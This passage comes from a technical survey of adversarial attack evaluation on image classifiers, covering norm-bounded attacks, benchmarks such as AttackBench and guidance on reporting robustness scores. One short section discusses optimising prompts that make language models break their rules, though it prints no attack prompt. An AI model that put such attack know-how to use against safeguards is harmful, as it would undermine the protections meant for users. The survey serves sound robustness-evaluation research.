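In the three-value example, suppose a step gives changes of (1.5, 0.9, 0.6). Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball subtracts 0.6 from each, which leaves (0.9, 0.3, 0), and clipping then cuts the first to 0.5. The result uses only 0.8 of the 1.2 budget and raises the objective by 3.7. An exact projection handles both limits together. It subtracts 0.4 from each change before clipping, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), the best point in the set. Croce and Hein found that the exact projection improved nearly every attack they tried and took about as long to compute.

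Handling limits badly can weaken an attack far more than that. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) added a cap on how much each pixel value could change to an ordinary ℓ1 budget. They tested a standard CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, and compared clipping the finished change to the cap with projecting onto the capped set after every step. Projecting during the attack added 45 points to APGD's success rate of 46.72%, and 88 points to the 3.83% rate of FMN, a minimum-norm attack. The final constraints were identical, but clipping at the end freed part of the ℓ1 budget when the optimiser could no longer use it elsewhere.

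### ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks on robust models

Good ℓ1 attacks can still score almost the same on models trained to resist them. Tramèr and Boneh compared SLIDE with EAD, a slower ℓ1 relative of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and with Pointwise, which uses no gradients. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8. These 2019 networks are much weaker than today's.

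| Training | SLIDE | EAD | Pointwise | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.2 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 19.4 | 17.6 | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 attacks | 66.6 | 66.6 | 84.7 | 66.2 |
| Both, averaged | 61.1 | 61.5 | 81.7 | 60.8 |
| Both, worst case | 63.1 | 63.0 | 83.4 | 62.5 |

SLIDE and EAD differ by at most 0.4 points on the networks whose training included ℓ1 attacks, and by 1.8 points on the network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. So attacks can score almost the same on an ℓ1 set, provided they take sensible steps and the model has been trained on ℓ1 perturbations.

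Their MNIST results are more worrying. They trained a network on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3, then attacked it in three norms:

| Budget | Gradient attacks | Attack without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | PGD 91.1% | Boundary Attack++ 98.5% |
| ℓ1, 10 | SLIDE 66.9% | Pointwise 15.0% |
| ℓ2, 2 | PGD 78.1%, C&W 78.4% | Boundary Attack 14.0% |

Under the ℓ2 budget, PGD and C&W give robust accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but both overstate the network's true robust accuracy by at least 64 points. This result shows that gradient attacks can share a blind spot.

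Tramèr and Boneh traced the problem to the network's first layer, which had learned to filter out pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past the threshold, so the objective is smooth within that budget and PGD works well. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can put more of the budget on one pixel and cross the threshold, but the gradient at 0 doesn't show that this would help. Whether the network masks its gradients therefore depends on the perturbation set.

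A 2026 comparison by Shirian and colleagues found a large gap between APGD and SLIDE on a more recent robust model. They ran each attack once, for 100 steps, and counted how many correctly classified images it broke. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ1 attacks, APGD broke 8.65% and SLIDE 7.80%. On one trained on several norms, SLIDE broke slightly more, 12.82% to APGD's 12.14%. But on an ImageNet transformer trained on ℓ∞ attacks, with an ℓ1 budget of 20, APGD broke 20.79% and SLIDE only 6.02% (152 and 44 of 731 images).

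Step density probably explains much of this gap. SLIDE changes a fixed 1% of values per step, about 1,505 on ImageNet, while changing about 40 is best for a budget of 20 if the objective is linear. SLIDE also broke just as many images when each value could move by at most 4/255, so it was already spreading its changes thinly. APGD lost more than 5% of its successes even with a cap of 64/255. However, SLIDE maximises a margin and APGD appears to have used cross-entropy, so the objective may account for some of the difference.

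### When a smaller set gives a higher success rate

Caps can also help detect when an optimiser misses adversarial examples. Any change that satisfies both the ℓ1 budget and a cap also satisfies the budget alone, so a perfect attack could never do better with the cap than without it.

On a standard ImageNet transformer, APGD with an ℓ1 budget of 20 broke 63.50% of 800 images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. The cap only removes perturbations from the set, so the uncapped run must have missed adversarial examples for at least 15.25% of the images, or 122 of them. The same optimiser searched the smaller, more cube-like set better.

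More searching narrows such gaps. On a standard ResNet-50, Shirian and colleagues ran APGD five times instead of once and kept the result with the highest loss. Its success rate rose from 88.71% to 92.43% without a cap and from 92.71% to 94.43% with a cap of 64/255, so the capped attack's lead fell from 4 points to 2. The remaining lead is unlikely to be due to chance, since after five runs only the capped attack succeeded on 18 images and only the uncapped one on 4 (p ≈ 0.004).

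### A Frank-Wolfe comparison in which little succeeds

Korotkova and Katrutsa compared PGD with several Frank-Wolfe methods under ℓ1 budgets and recommend plain Frank-Wolfe. Besides the logistic regression discussed earlier, they attacked two CIFAR-10 models with standard training. The table gives accuracy after ten steps at their largest budget, 64/255.

| Attack | ResNet-56 | Vision transformer |
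|---|---|---|
| None | 94.37% | 97.28% |
| PGD | 94.19% | 97.28% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 92.08% | 92.08% |
| Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 92.13% | 97.22% |
| Away-step Frank-Wolfe | 92.10% | not reported |

The two figures of 92.08% are almost certainly a copying error. For ten-step Frank-Wolfe, the transformer's accuracies at all four budgets are identical to those of ResNet-56, as is the average number of changed pixel values. If the transformer's row were correct, going from five to ten steps at a budget of 8/255 would have lowered its accuracy from 97.27% to 94.0%, although five steps had broken just one image in 10,000. The paper's claim that plain Frank-Wolfe is the strongest attack on the transformer rests mainly on this row. Without it, every ℓ1 attack leaves the transformer's accuracy between 97.21% and 97.28%.

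These scores are close because the attacks have little effect. A budget of 64/255 lets the attacker change one colour channel of one pixel by a quarter of its range, and is about 48 times smaller than the common budget of 12. The FGSM row in the paper's tables, where ResNet-56 falls to 20.9% at the same nominal budget, can't be compared with the others because it uses the ℓ∞ norm, which allows up to 3,072 times as much total change.

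Even on ResNet-56, where the gap was small, Frank-Wolfe was much stronger than PGD, breaking about 229 images compared with about 18. This version of PGD spread its budget over 2,957 pixel values on average, so each moved by less than 0.0001. Its steps were far too dense for such a small budget, whereas Tramèr and Boneh set out to fix steps that were too sparse.

Tramèr and Boneh had found Frank-Wolfe much weaker than SLIDE. The difference in budgets may explain the conflict. A Frank-Wolfe step puts the whole budget on one pixel value, which works with a budget of 0.25 but goes far outside the pixel range at 7.8. Tramèr and Boneh instead blamed the attack's shrinking step size, which they thought gives the early steps too much influence. That explanation is doubtful if the attack used the usual weights, which favour recent steps.

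### Counting changed pixels

An ℓ0 budget limits how many pixel values can change, but each can change as far as the pixel range allows. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to choose ten values from the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

If the objective were linear, that number wouldn't matter, because the attacker could multiply each gradient entry by the distance its pixel value can move and pick the ten largest results. The search becomes combinatorial when pixel values interact, because the best pair may not include the best single value. Interactions are more likely to matter here than under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because each chosen value can move up to 32 times as far.

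The set isn't convex either. If the attacker may change only one value, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are both allowed, but their average, (0.25, 0.25), changes two. Frank-Wolfe relies on such averages staying inside the set, so it doesn't apply directly.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, note that finding the smallest successful change of this kind is NP-hard. Their attack replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation:

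Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a changed pixel value, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack minimises the sum of these counts, divided by the number of pixel values, plus a loss that drops to zero once the model misclassifies the image. The approximation tends to leave many tiny changes, so after each step the attack sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises while the model misclassifies the image, which removes more changes, and falls while the model classifies it correctly.

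Cinà and colleagues describe earlier ℓ0 attacks as either accurate but slow or fast but inaccurate. They report that, in almost 450 comparisons on 18 models, σ-zero succeeded more often, changed fewer values and was more efficient than all its competitors. If they are right, ℓ0 attacks differ too much to be used interchangeably.

### Patches, rotations and unrestricted changes

A patch attack may change everything inside a small region and nothing outside it. For a 5-by-5 patch at a fixed place on a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation set is a box with 75 adjustable values. Gradient steps and clipping work as usual, but each value can move across its entire range. If β stayed the same, the bound βε² would be about 1,000 times as large as at 8/255. In practice β would be lower, since far fewer values can change, but the objective can still curve much more within the box. Choosing the patch's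 position adds a discrete choice. A 5-by-5 patch fits in 784 places on an image this small, few enough to try one by one, though searching at each place multiplies the computation.

Rotations and translations change almost every pixel value in a strongly nonlinear way, but an angle and two distances are enough to describe them. Tramèr and Boneh could therefore try a full grid of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels, without needing a gradient optimiser. This leaves little room for two careful evaluators to disagree.

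The difficulty returns when the attacker can combine a rotation with pixel changes. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against both and compared two attackers. One could choose either type of change for each image, and the other could mix them, using part of each budget:

| Dataset and types of change | Accuracy, one type per image | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation-translation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
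| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation-translation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

If the objective is linear over both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 set, mixing the two gains nothing, because half of each budget gives half of each gain, and the average of two gains can't exceed the larger one. The 3.1-point drop in the last row therefore roughly indicates how far the network is from linear. Tramèr and Boneh treat it as small enough to fit the linear prediction. Adding rotations lowers accuracy three times as much on CIFAR-10, and they prove that such a mixture can be stronger even when the classifier is linear.

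Unrestricted attacks have no norm limit and allow any change that doesn't alter the label a person would give the image. No formula defines this set of allowed images, so an attack can't project onto it. One attack can also have a higher success rate than another because it produces more images that people would label differently from the originals, and an evaluator has to check for this before comparing the two.

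### Global optimisers at larger budgets

Seven general-purpose optimisers, tested without access to gradients, show how far apart methods can get as an ℓ∞ set grows. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* used a genetic algorithm, four versions of differential evolution (DE, JADE, SADE and SHADE), Grey Wolf and INFO. Each kept a population of 500 candidate changes and updated it for up to 500 rounds. The objective was cross-entropy minus α times the squared length of the change. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images each optimiser broke on a standard network, without the penalty and with α = 0.1:

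| Optimiser | ε = 0.01, α = 0 | ε = 0.1, α = 0 | ε = 0.2, α = 0 | ε = 0.01, α = 0.1 | ε = 0.1, α = 0.1 | ε = 0.2, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DE | 2.60 | 28.57 | 59.74 | 3.90 | 59.74 | 74.03 |
| Genetic algorithm | 2.60 | 24.68 | 57.14 | 2.60 | 61.04 | 97.40 |
| Grey Wolf | 0.00 | 1.30 | 10.39 | 0.00 | 32.47 | 62.34 |
| INFO | 1.30 | 25.97 | 53.25 | 1.30 | 25.97 | 53.25 |
| JADE | 1.30 | 27.27 | 54.55 | 2.60 | 50.65 | 81.82 |
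| SADE | 2.60 | 28.57 | 55.84 | 1.30 | 37.66 | 66.23 |
| SHADE | 2.60 | 25.97 | 55.84 | 2.60 | 40.26 | 89.61 |
| Largest difference | 2.60 | 27.27 | 49.35 | 3.90 | 35.07 | 44.15 |

The optimisers score within 4 points of one another at a budget of 0.01 and up to 49 points apart at 0.2, which is more than six times the usual budget. The small-set argument predicts this widening, but the scores at 0.01 are close only because almost every attack fails.

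Without the penalty, six of the seven optimisers also score within 6.5 points of one another at every budget. The percentages fit a sample of only 77 images, so the gap is at most five images. This agreement may be poor evidence about the optimisers, because every successful run without the penalty had its first success at the first count. That suggests the successes came from the random starting population and the later search broke no additional images. Grey Wolf, the seventh optimiser, did much worse, and the paper doesn't explain why.

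The optimisers differ much more clearly with the penalty. The genetic algorithm's success rate at 0.2 rises from 57.14% to 97.40%, while INFO's stays at 53.25%. The penalty doesn't change which images have adversarial examples within the budget, so without it the genetic algorithm must have missed adversarial examples for at least 40% of the images, even though each run could test up to 250,000 candidates.

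The ImageNet results are similar but come from even fewer images, apparently 20. No optimiser succeeded at 0.01. At 0.2 without the penalty, success rates ranged from 15% for Grey Wolf to 100% for DE.

### Prompts for language models

An attacker who wants a language model to break its rules changes text instead of pixel values. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. A CIFAR-10 perturbation set has far more corners, but when the objective is nearly linear, the attacker can choose each pixel value separately.

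An attacker can't change a prompt in small steps. They can compute a gradient with respect to the numbers that represent a token, but most points in that space don't correspond to any token. Replacing one token with another is a large change that can alter the meaning of the rest of the prompt, so the gradient at the original token may not predict the effect well. The best choice for one position also depends on the tokens in the others.

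There is also no agreed budget for text. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 keeps an image recognisable, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting a whole paragraph can preserve its meaning. Evaluators often place no limit on the wording, so the perturbation set is closer to an unrestricted one. Success is harder to define too, because someone has to judge whether the model's answer breaks the rules.

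The argument that a small perturbation set makes optimisers agree therefore gives no reason to expect different attacks on a language model to have similar success rates. Two attacks may search entirely different kinds of prompt, so a low success rate for one is weak evidence about the other.

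## Choosing and reporting an attack

On an ordinary adversarially trained image classifier at 8/255, a better optimiser changes the score by about a tenth of a point, while a weak objective or a faulty attack can change it by far more. This suggests the following order of work:

1. Check for masked gradients. Attack a few hundred images with PGD, with Square, and with changes computed on a different model. If either of the attacks that ignore the model's gradients beats PGD, the gradients are misleading. Scores on such models can be tens of points too high, so repair the attack before doing anything else.
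2. Maximise a margin, preferably the probability margin. In PGD, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 2.63 points compared with cross-entropy, and it costs no more to run. The plain logit margin does nearly as well on CIFAR-10 but sometimes loses to cross-entropy on ImageNet.
3. Aim at several wrong classes, because the class with the highest logit may not be the easiest to reach. On strong models this usually breaks another 5 to 19 images out of 10,000.
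4. Use code that someone has compared with the original, and confirm that it returns the best point it found and not the last one. Two versions of the same attack can differ more than two different attacks do.
5. Increase the number of steps until the score stops falling.
6. Run a second attack on the surviving images, and choose it for the images it adds. After PMA, plain PGD with cross-entropy breaks at most three more images out of 10,000, so it is a poor choice. Targeted APGD is a good one, and it also takes care of the third step.

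### When to stop

Liu and colleagues tuned their SDM attack separately for different numbers of steps. For each number of steps, the table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that SDM broke with the best schedule they found, on two robust ResNet-34 networks at 8/255.

| Steps | Standard adversarial training | MART |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.87 | 52.78 |
| 20 | 58.34 | 54.21 |
| 50 | 58.65 | 54.36 |
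| 500 | 58.79 | 54.43 |

Ten extra steps at the start break about 1.5% more of the images, but the last 450 steps add only 0.14 and 0.07 points. It is reasonable to keep doubling the number of steps until a doubling breaks fewer than about five more images in 10,000, since repeated runs of AutoAttack can differ by four images.

When an attack's score levels off, this shows only that more steps of the same attack would break few additional images. On the network with standard adversarial training, PGD with cross-entropy broke 56.55% of the images after 500 steps, fewer than SDM broke after ten. An evaluator who ran only PGD would have underestimated the network's vulnerability by more than two percentage points.

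An attack's score can also improve slowly because of how the attack divides its iterations. In the same paper, APGD kept improving until it had used about 500 iterations. But Liu and colleagues split those iterations among five or ten restarts, so with a total of 20 iterations each run had only four. One long run is usually better when the total is this small.

### AttackBench and the choice of code

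AttackBench is the most useful guide to the fourth step. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. If an attack reaches the limit, AttackBench stops it and keeps the best adversarial example found so far. Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks with default settings on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models, including undefended networks and one that masks its gradients.

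They rank attacks by the size of the smallest successful change. To find it, a fixed-budget attack such as PGD has to run at several budgets, and all those runs count towards the 2,000 passes.

Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest change an attack finds for image i, and dᵢ* the smallest that any of the attacks finds. Let ε₀ be the budget at which the attacks together break every image. The attack's optimality on that model is then

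optimality = Σ (ε₀ − dᵢ) / Σ (ε₀ − dᵢ*)

where the sums run over the images the model classifies correctly, and any dᵢ above ε₀ counts as ε₀. (Cinà and colleagues define it with areas under curves of robust accuracy against budget, which gives the same number.) An attack scores 100% if it matches the smallest known change on every image, and 0% if it finds nothing within ε₀. Its final score is the average over the models.

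The measure compares attacks with the best known result, not the true optimum, so they lose no points for an adversarial example that all of them miss.

### Why attacks that tie at 8/255 can differ in optimality

Suppose two attacks find the following changes for four images, in units of 1/255:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smallest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
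| 3 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

At 8/255 both attacks break the first two images, so both give a robust accuracy of 50%. Robust accuracy at a single budget depends only on whether each change is above or below 8, so it doesn't reflect that A found smaller changes for two images and B for one. With ε₀ = 16, attack A has an optimality of 29/31 (94%) and attack B has 27/31 (87%).

In AttackBench's ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10, APGD has an average optimality of 97.5% and PGD 93.2%. This 4.3-point gap is far larger than the 0.18-point gap between their robust accuracies in Xie and colleagues' cross-entropy comparison. However, the two gaps are on different scales, and the AttackBench average includes undefended and masked models. The implementations may also maximise different objectives by default.

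Ranking attacks by the size of the changes they find is therefore a sensitive way to compare optimisers, but an attack can rank higher for improvements that an evaluator doesn't need. Shrinking a successful change from 5/255 to 4/255, for example, doesn't affect how many images survive at 8/255.

### The leading attacks and the versions of APGD

The table lists the two highest-ranked attacks for each norm, with their optimality in per cent.

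| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9 | DDN 98.6, targeted APGD 98.1 |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD 97.6, APGD 97.5 | Targeted APGD 99.2, PDPGD and FMN 98.2 |

As it searches, PDPGD adjusts the weight it puts on the size of the change. DDN controls the length of the change separately from its direction and shortens it after each success.

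The top two attacks are 12 to 13 points apart under ℓ0 and at most one point apart under ℓ∞. No attack reached 100%, which Cinà and colleagues take as a reason to combine several.

The gaps between versions of APGD are much larger:

| Dataset and norm | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | Original code, 90.9 | ART library, 25.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Original code, 97.5 | ART library, 77.5 |
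| ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib library, 95.9 | Original code, 36.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib library, 97.0 | Original code, 39.1 |

Cinà and colleagues trace the weak ART results to a default setting. ART starts APGD from five random points, while the original code and AdvLib use one. If each start takes 100 steps, a run uses 200 passes with one start and 1,000 with five. Within the 2,000-pass limit, the search can then try ten budgets with one start but only two with five, so ART's search ends before it reaches small changes.

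This explanation makes the gap less alarming. A search over budgets doesn't affect an evaluator who runs ART's version once at 8/255 with enough compute to finish, and the extra starts might help.

The ImageNet gap is harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that the original code maximised cross-entropy, while AdvLib uses DLR by default. But the two versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10 despite the different losses, and nobody seems to have isolated the cause.

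Other differences are easier to miss. Some versions of FAB and C&W compute the gradients of two logits separately, which doubles the number of backward passes. Cinà and colleagues also found code that crashes on particular inputs. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, advises practitioners to audit an implementation before relying on it. One simple audit is to attack a RobustBench model and compare the score with the published one. On CIFAR models the two scores should agree closely, since Xie and colleagues' AutoAttack scores for 18 of them are within 0.04 points of the leaderboard's. On ImageNet, the audit should use the same sample of images as the leaderboard, because a different sample can shift the score.

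### What extra computation buys

Xie and colleagues timed several attacks on the ImageNet model Swin-B, using a single RTX 3090 graphics card. They took the images from CC1M, their own collection of a million web images. The images have no class labels, so the last column gives the percentage of the model's predictions that each attack failed to change.

| Attack | Seconds | Predictions unchanged |
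|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 766 | 22.24 |
| PGD, DLR | 700 | 19.20 |
| PGD, probability margin | 742 | 16.78 |
| PMA | 718 | 16.64 |
| AutoAttack | 22,328 | 16.54 |

Changing PGD's objective from cross-entropy to the probability margin improves the result by 5.46 points and takes no longer. Switching from PMA to AutoAttack improves it by 0.10 points but takes six more hours. PMA takes about 3% of AutoAttack's running time.

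PMA followed by targeted APGD takes about 25% of AutoAttack's time, according to Xie and colleagues. Their scores show that this pair is also slightly stronger than AutoAttack on models with useful gradients. However, AutoAttack's scores can be compared with those on the leaderboard, and it includes Square, which helps to detect masked gradients.

Liu and colleagues report a similar saving on Swin-L, a larger model, at 8/255. AutoAttack took 111.92 hours on one NVIDIA L40S card and broke 70.52% of the images, while 100 steps of SDM took 3.12 hours and broke 70.31%. The saving depends on how many steps SDM runs. On the CIFAR datasets, they ran it for 500 steps and report that it used 15% to 20% as much compute as AutoAttack. In both papers, the researchers who timed the attacks had also designed the faster one.

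Step counts are a poor substitute for these timings. Xie and colleagues counted 4,900 steps for AutoAttack, while Melamed and colleagues counted up to 9,727 passes. The figures differ partly because a gradient step needs two passes and a query needs only one. The actual amount of computation also depends on how many images are still classified correctly after the first attacks in the ensemble.

An evaluator with plenty of computing time can improve AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues replaced its APGD runs with SDM, and the new ensemble broke 0.41 percentage points more of the images, on average, across eight CIFAR networks.

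### Does tuning still matter?

Older attacks needed careful tuning. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, tested attacks on six models with up to 96 settings each. The baseline for their own new attack, PGD and C&W was the best result from eight settings and five repetitions. Using one setting instead of eight reduced performance by about 4%, and also cutting the repetitions to one brought the loss to between 15% and 19%. C&W performed almost 50% worse when its learning rate was wrong by a factor of ten. PGD was less sensitive but still did much worse when its steps were too small.

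After tuning, the three attacks gave nearly the same accuracy on the model with a small perturbation budget, but not on the one with a large budget. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, accuracy was 57.1% under PGD, 57.1% under PGD with Adam updates and 57.0% under the new attack. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with a budget of 0.33, the corresponding accuracies were 60.1%, 53.4% and 49.1%.

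Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, automated the tuning of FMN, an attack that alternates between changing the image and adjusting the budget. For nine robust CIFAR-10 models, their program searched for good settings with each combination of loss, optimiser and step-size schedule. Mean robust accuracy at 8/255 ranged from 64% to 68% across optimisers and schedules with a logit margin loss, and from 83% to 96% with cross-entropy. AutoAttack's mean was 64%, so extensive tuning didn't make up for using cross-entropy.

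The small differences in that experiment mean little, because every FMN score is a multiple of two percentage points, which suggests that each came from only 50 images. But the gap of at least 15 points between the objectives is too large and consistent to be due to chance. *HO-FMN* (2024), a longer paper on the method, also finds the tuned attack competitive, and warns that each additional setting lengthens the search.

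Both studies suggest that Adam isn't inherently a bad optimiser for attacks. In tests by Brendel and colleagues, PGD with Adam updates matched plain PGD on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and beat it on the MNIST one, and the best FMN combination also used Adam. Adam's poor results in experiments by Xie and colleagues probably came from using a single set of parameters or the tanh change of variables.

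Recent attacks with shrinking step sizes need much less tuning. Xie and colleagues varied the length of PMA's first stage, normally 25 steps, from 15 to 35 on six models, and robust accuracy changed by at most 0.07 points. This excludes one ImageNet figure that is 1.6 points higher than its neighbours, which looks like a copying error because it is identical to the figure below it. Changing the relative weight of the two probabilities in the objective by a quarter in either direction moved the score by at most 0.10 points.

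Tuning still matters when an attack has few steps. A better schedule improved SDM by an average of 3.4 points at 10 steps, but only 0.19 at 20 and about 0.03 at 50. An evaluator who can run 100 steps should use the published defaults and spend any remaining time on a second attack.

### When a more elaborate optimiser is worth its cost

A specialised optimiser is worth using under an ℓ0 budget, where σ-zero scores at least 12 points higher in optimality than the next-best attack. Under ℓ1, the attack needs steps and projections designed for that constraint, but several competent methods then do about equally well. A better search can also help more when the ℓ∞ budget is large or the model's gradients change rapidly.

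For an unfamiliar model, the evaluator can compare a simple and an elaborate attack in a pilot test, running both on the same 1,000 images with the same objective and number of passes. If the elaborate attack breaks no image that the simple one missed, it would probably add less than 0.3 percentage points to the attack success rate on a larger sample of the same kind. Detecting a gain of 0.1 points requires many more images.

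### What to report

Every evaluation should report the exact model and test images, the accuracy without an attack, the norm and the budget. For each attack, it should also report the objective, target classes, number of steps and restarts, step-size rule, library version, passes per image and running time.

It should also include the outcome for each image. For 10,000 images this takes a file of 10,000 zeros and ones, which lets other researchers run the paired significance test and combine the results with those of later attacks. What else to report depends on the purpose:

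| Purpose | Additional information |
|---|---|
| Ranking two defences | Scores for both under the same set of attacks, and under an attack adapted to each |
| Supporting a safety claim | Where the test images came from, what attackers the claim covers, and a certified lower bound if one exists |
| Training a model | The cost of the training attack, and robust accuracy under a separate, stronger attack |
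| Showing that a new attack is better | How each attack was tuned, which images only one of them broke, and results on several kinds of model |

**Ranking two defences.** A gap of 0.1 points between two defences almost never matters, because separately trained models can fail on different images. If exactly one of the two models withstands the attack on 500 of 10,000 images, the gap must reach about 0.44 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The attack may also overestimate one model's robustness more than the other's. The mixing model in the comparison by Xie and colleagues ranks first of ten under PGD with cross-entropy, third under AutoAttack and fifth under the 17-attack cascade.

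**Supporting a safety claim.** An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it can disprove a claim of robustness but can't certify one. A difference of a tenth of a point matters if the claim sets a threshold on a fixed test set. AutoAttack leaves the top CIFAR-10 model with 71.10% accuracy and the cascade leaves it with 71.00%, so only the cascade would disprove a claim that the model keeps at least 71.05%.

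For a claim about future images, a difference that small is within the sampling error, which is about 0.45 points for a score near 71% on 10,000 images. The source of the images can affect the score far more. Xie and colleagues ran PMA on the top five ImageNet models from RobustBench, and the share of predictions that survived the attack fell from above 59% on ImageNet images to below 19% on CC1M. Many of the web images in CC1M may not fit any ImageNet class, so the models' predictions on them could be unusually easy to change. Even so, a score on benchmark photographs is weak evidence about a system that will receive other images. This also matters for regulation because the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

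**Training a model.** The training attack runs on every batch, so its speed matters more than a tenth of a point in attack strength. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, training with 16 PGD steps instead of four added less than a quarter of a point of robust accuracy, though one or two steps were too few. It makes sense to train with the fastest attack that avoids catastrophic overfitting, and to check the network regularly with multi-step PGD, because this overfitting can set in within a single epoch. A difference of 0.1 points between two trained networks could easily come from randomness in training, so a claim of improvement needs several training runs of each.

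**Showing that a new attack is better.** A 0.1-point difference can be a real improvement because both attacks run on the same model and images. A paired test shows whether chance could explain it. Researchers should repeat both attacks with new random starts. They should also give both attacks the same loss and number of passes, or they may credit the optimiser with a gain that came from a different loss or extra passes.

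Even a real gain may have little practical value. An evaluator who already runs PMA and targeted APGD needs to know how many of the surviving images the new attack breaks and how long that takes.
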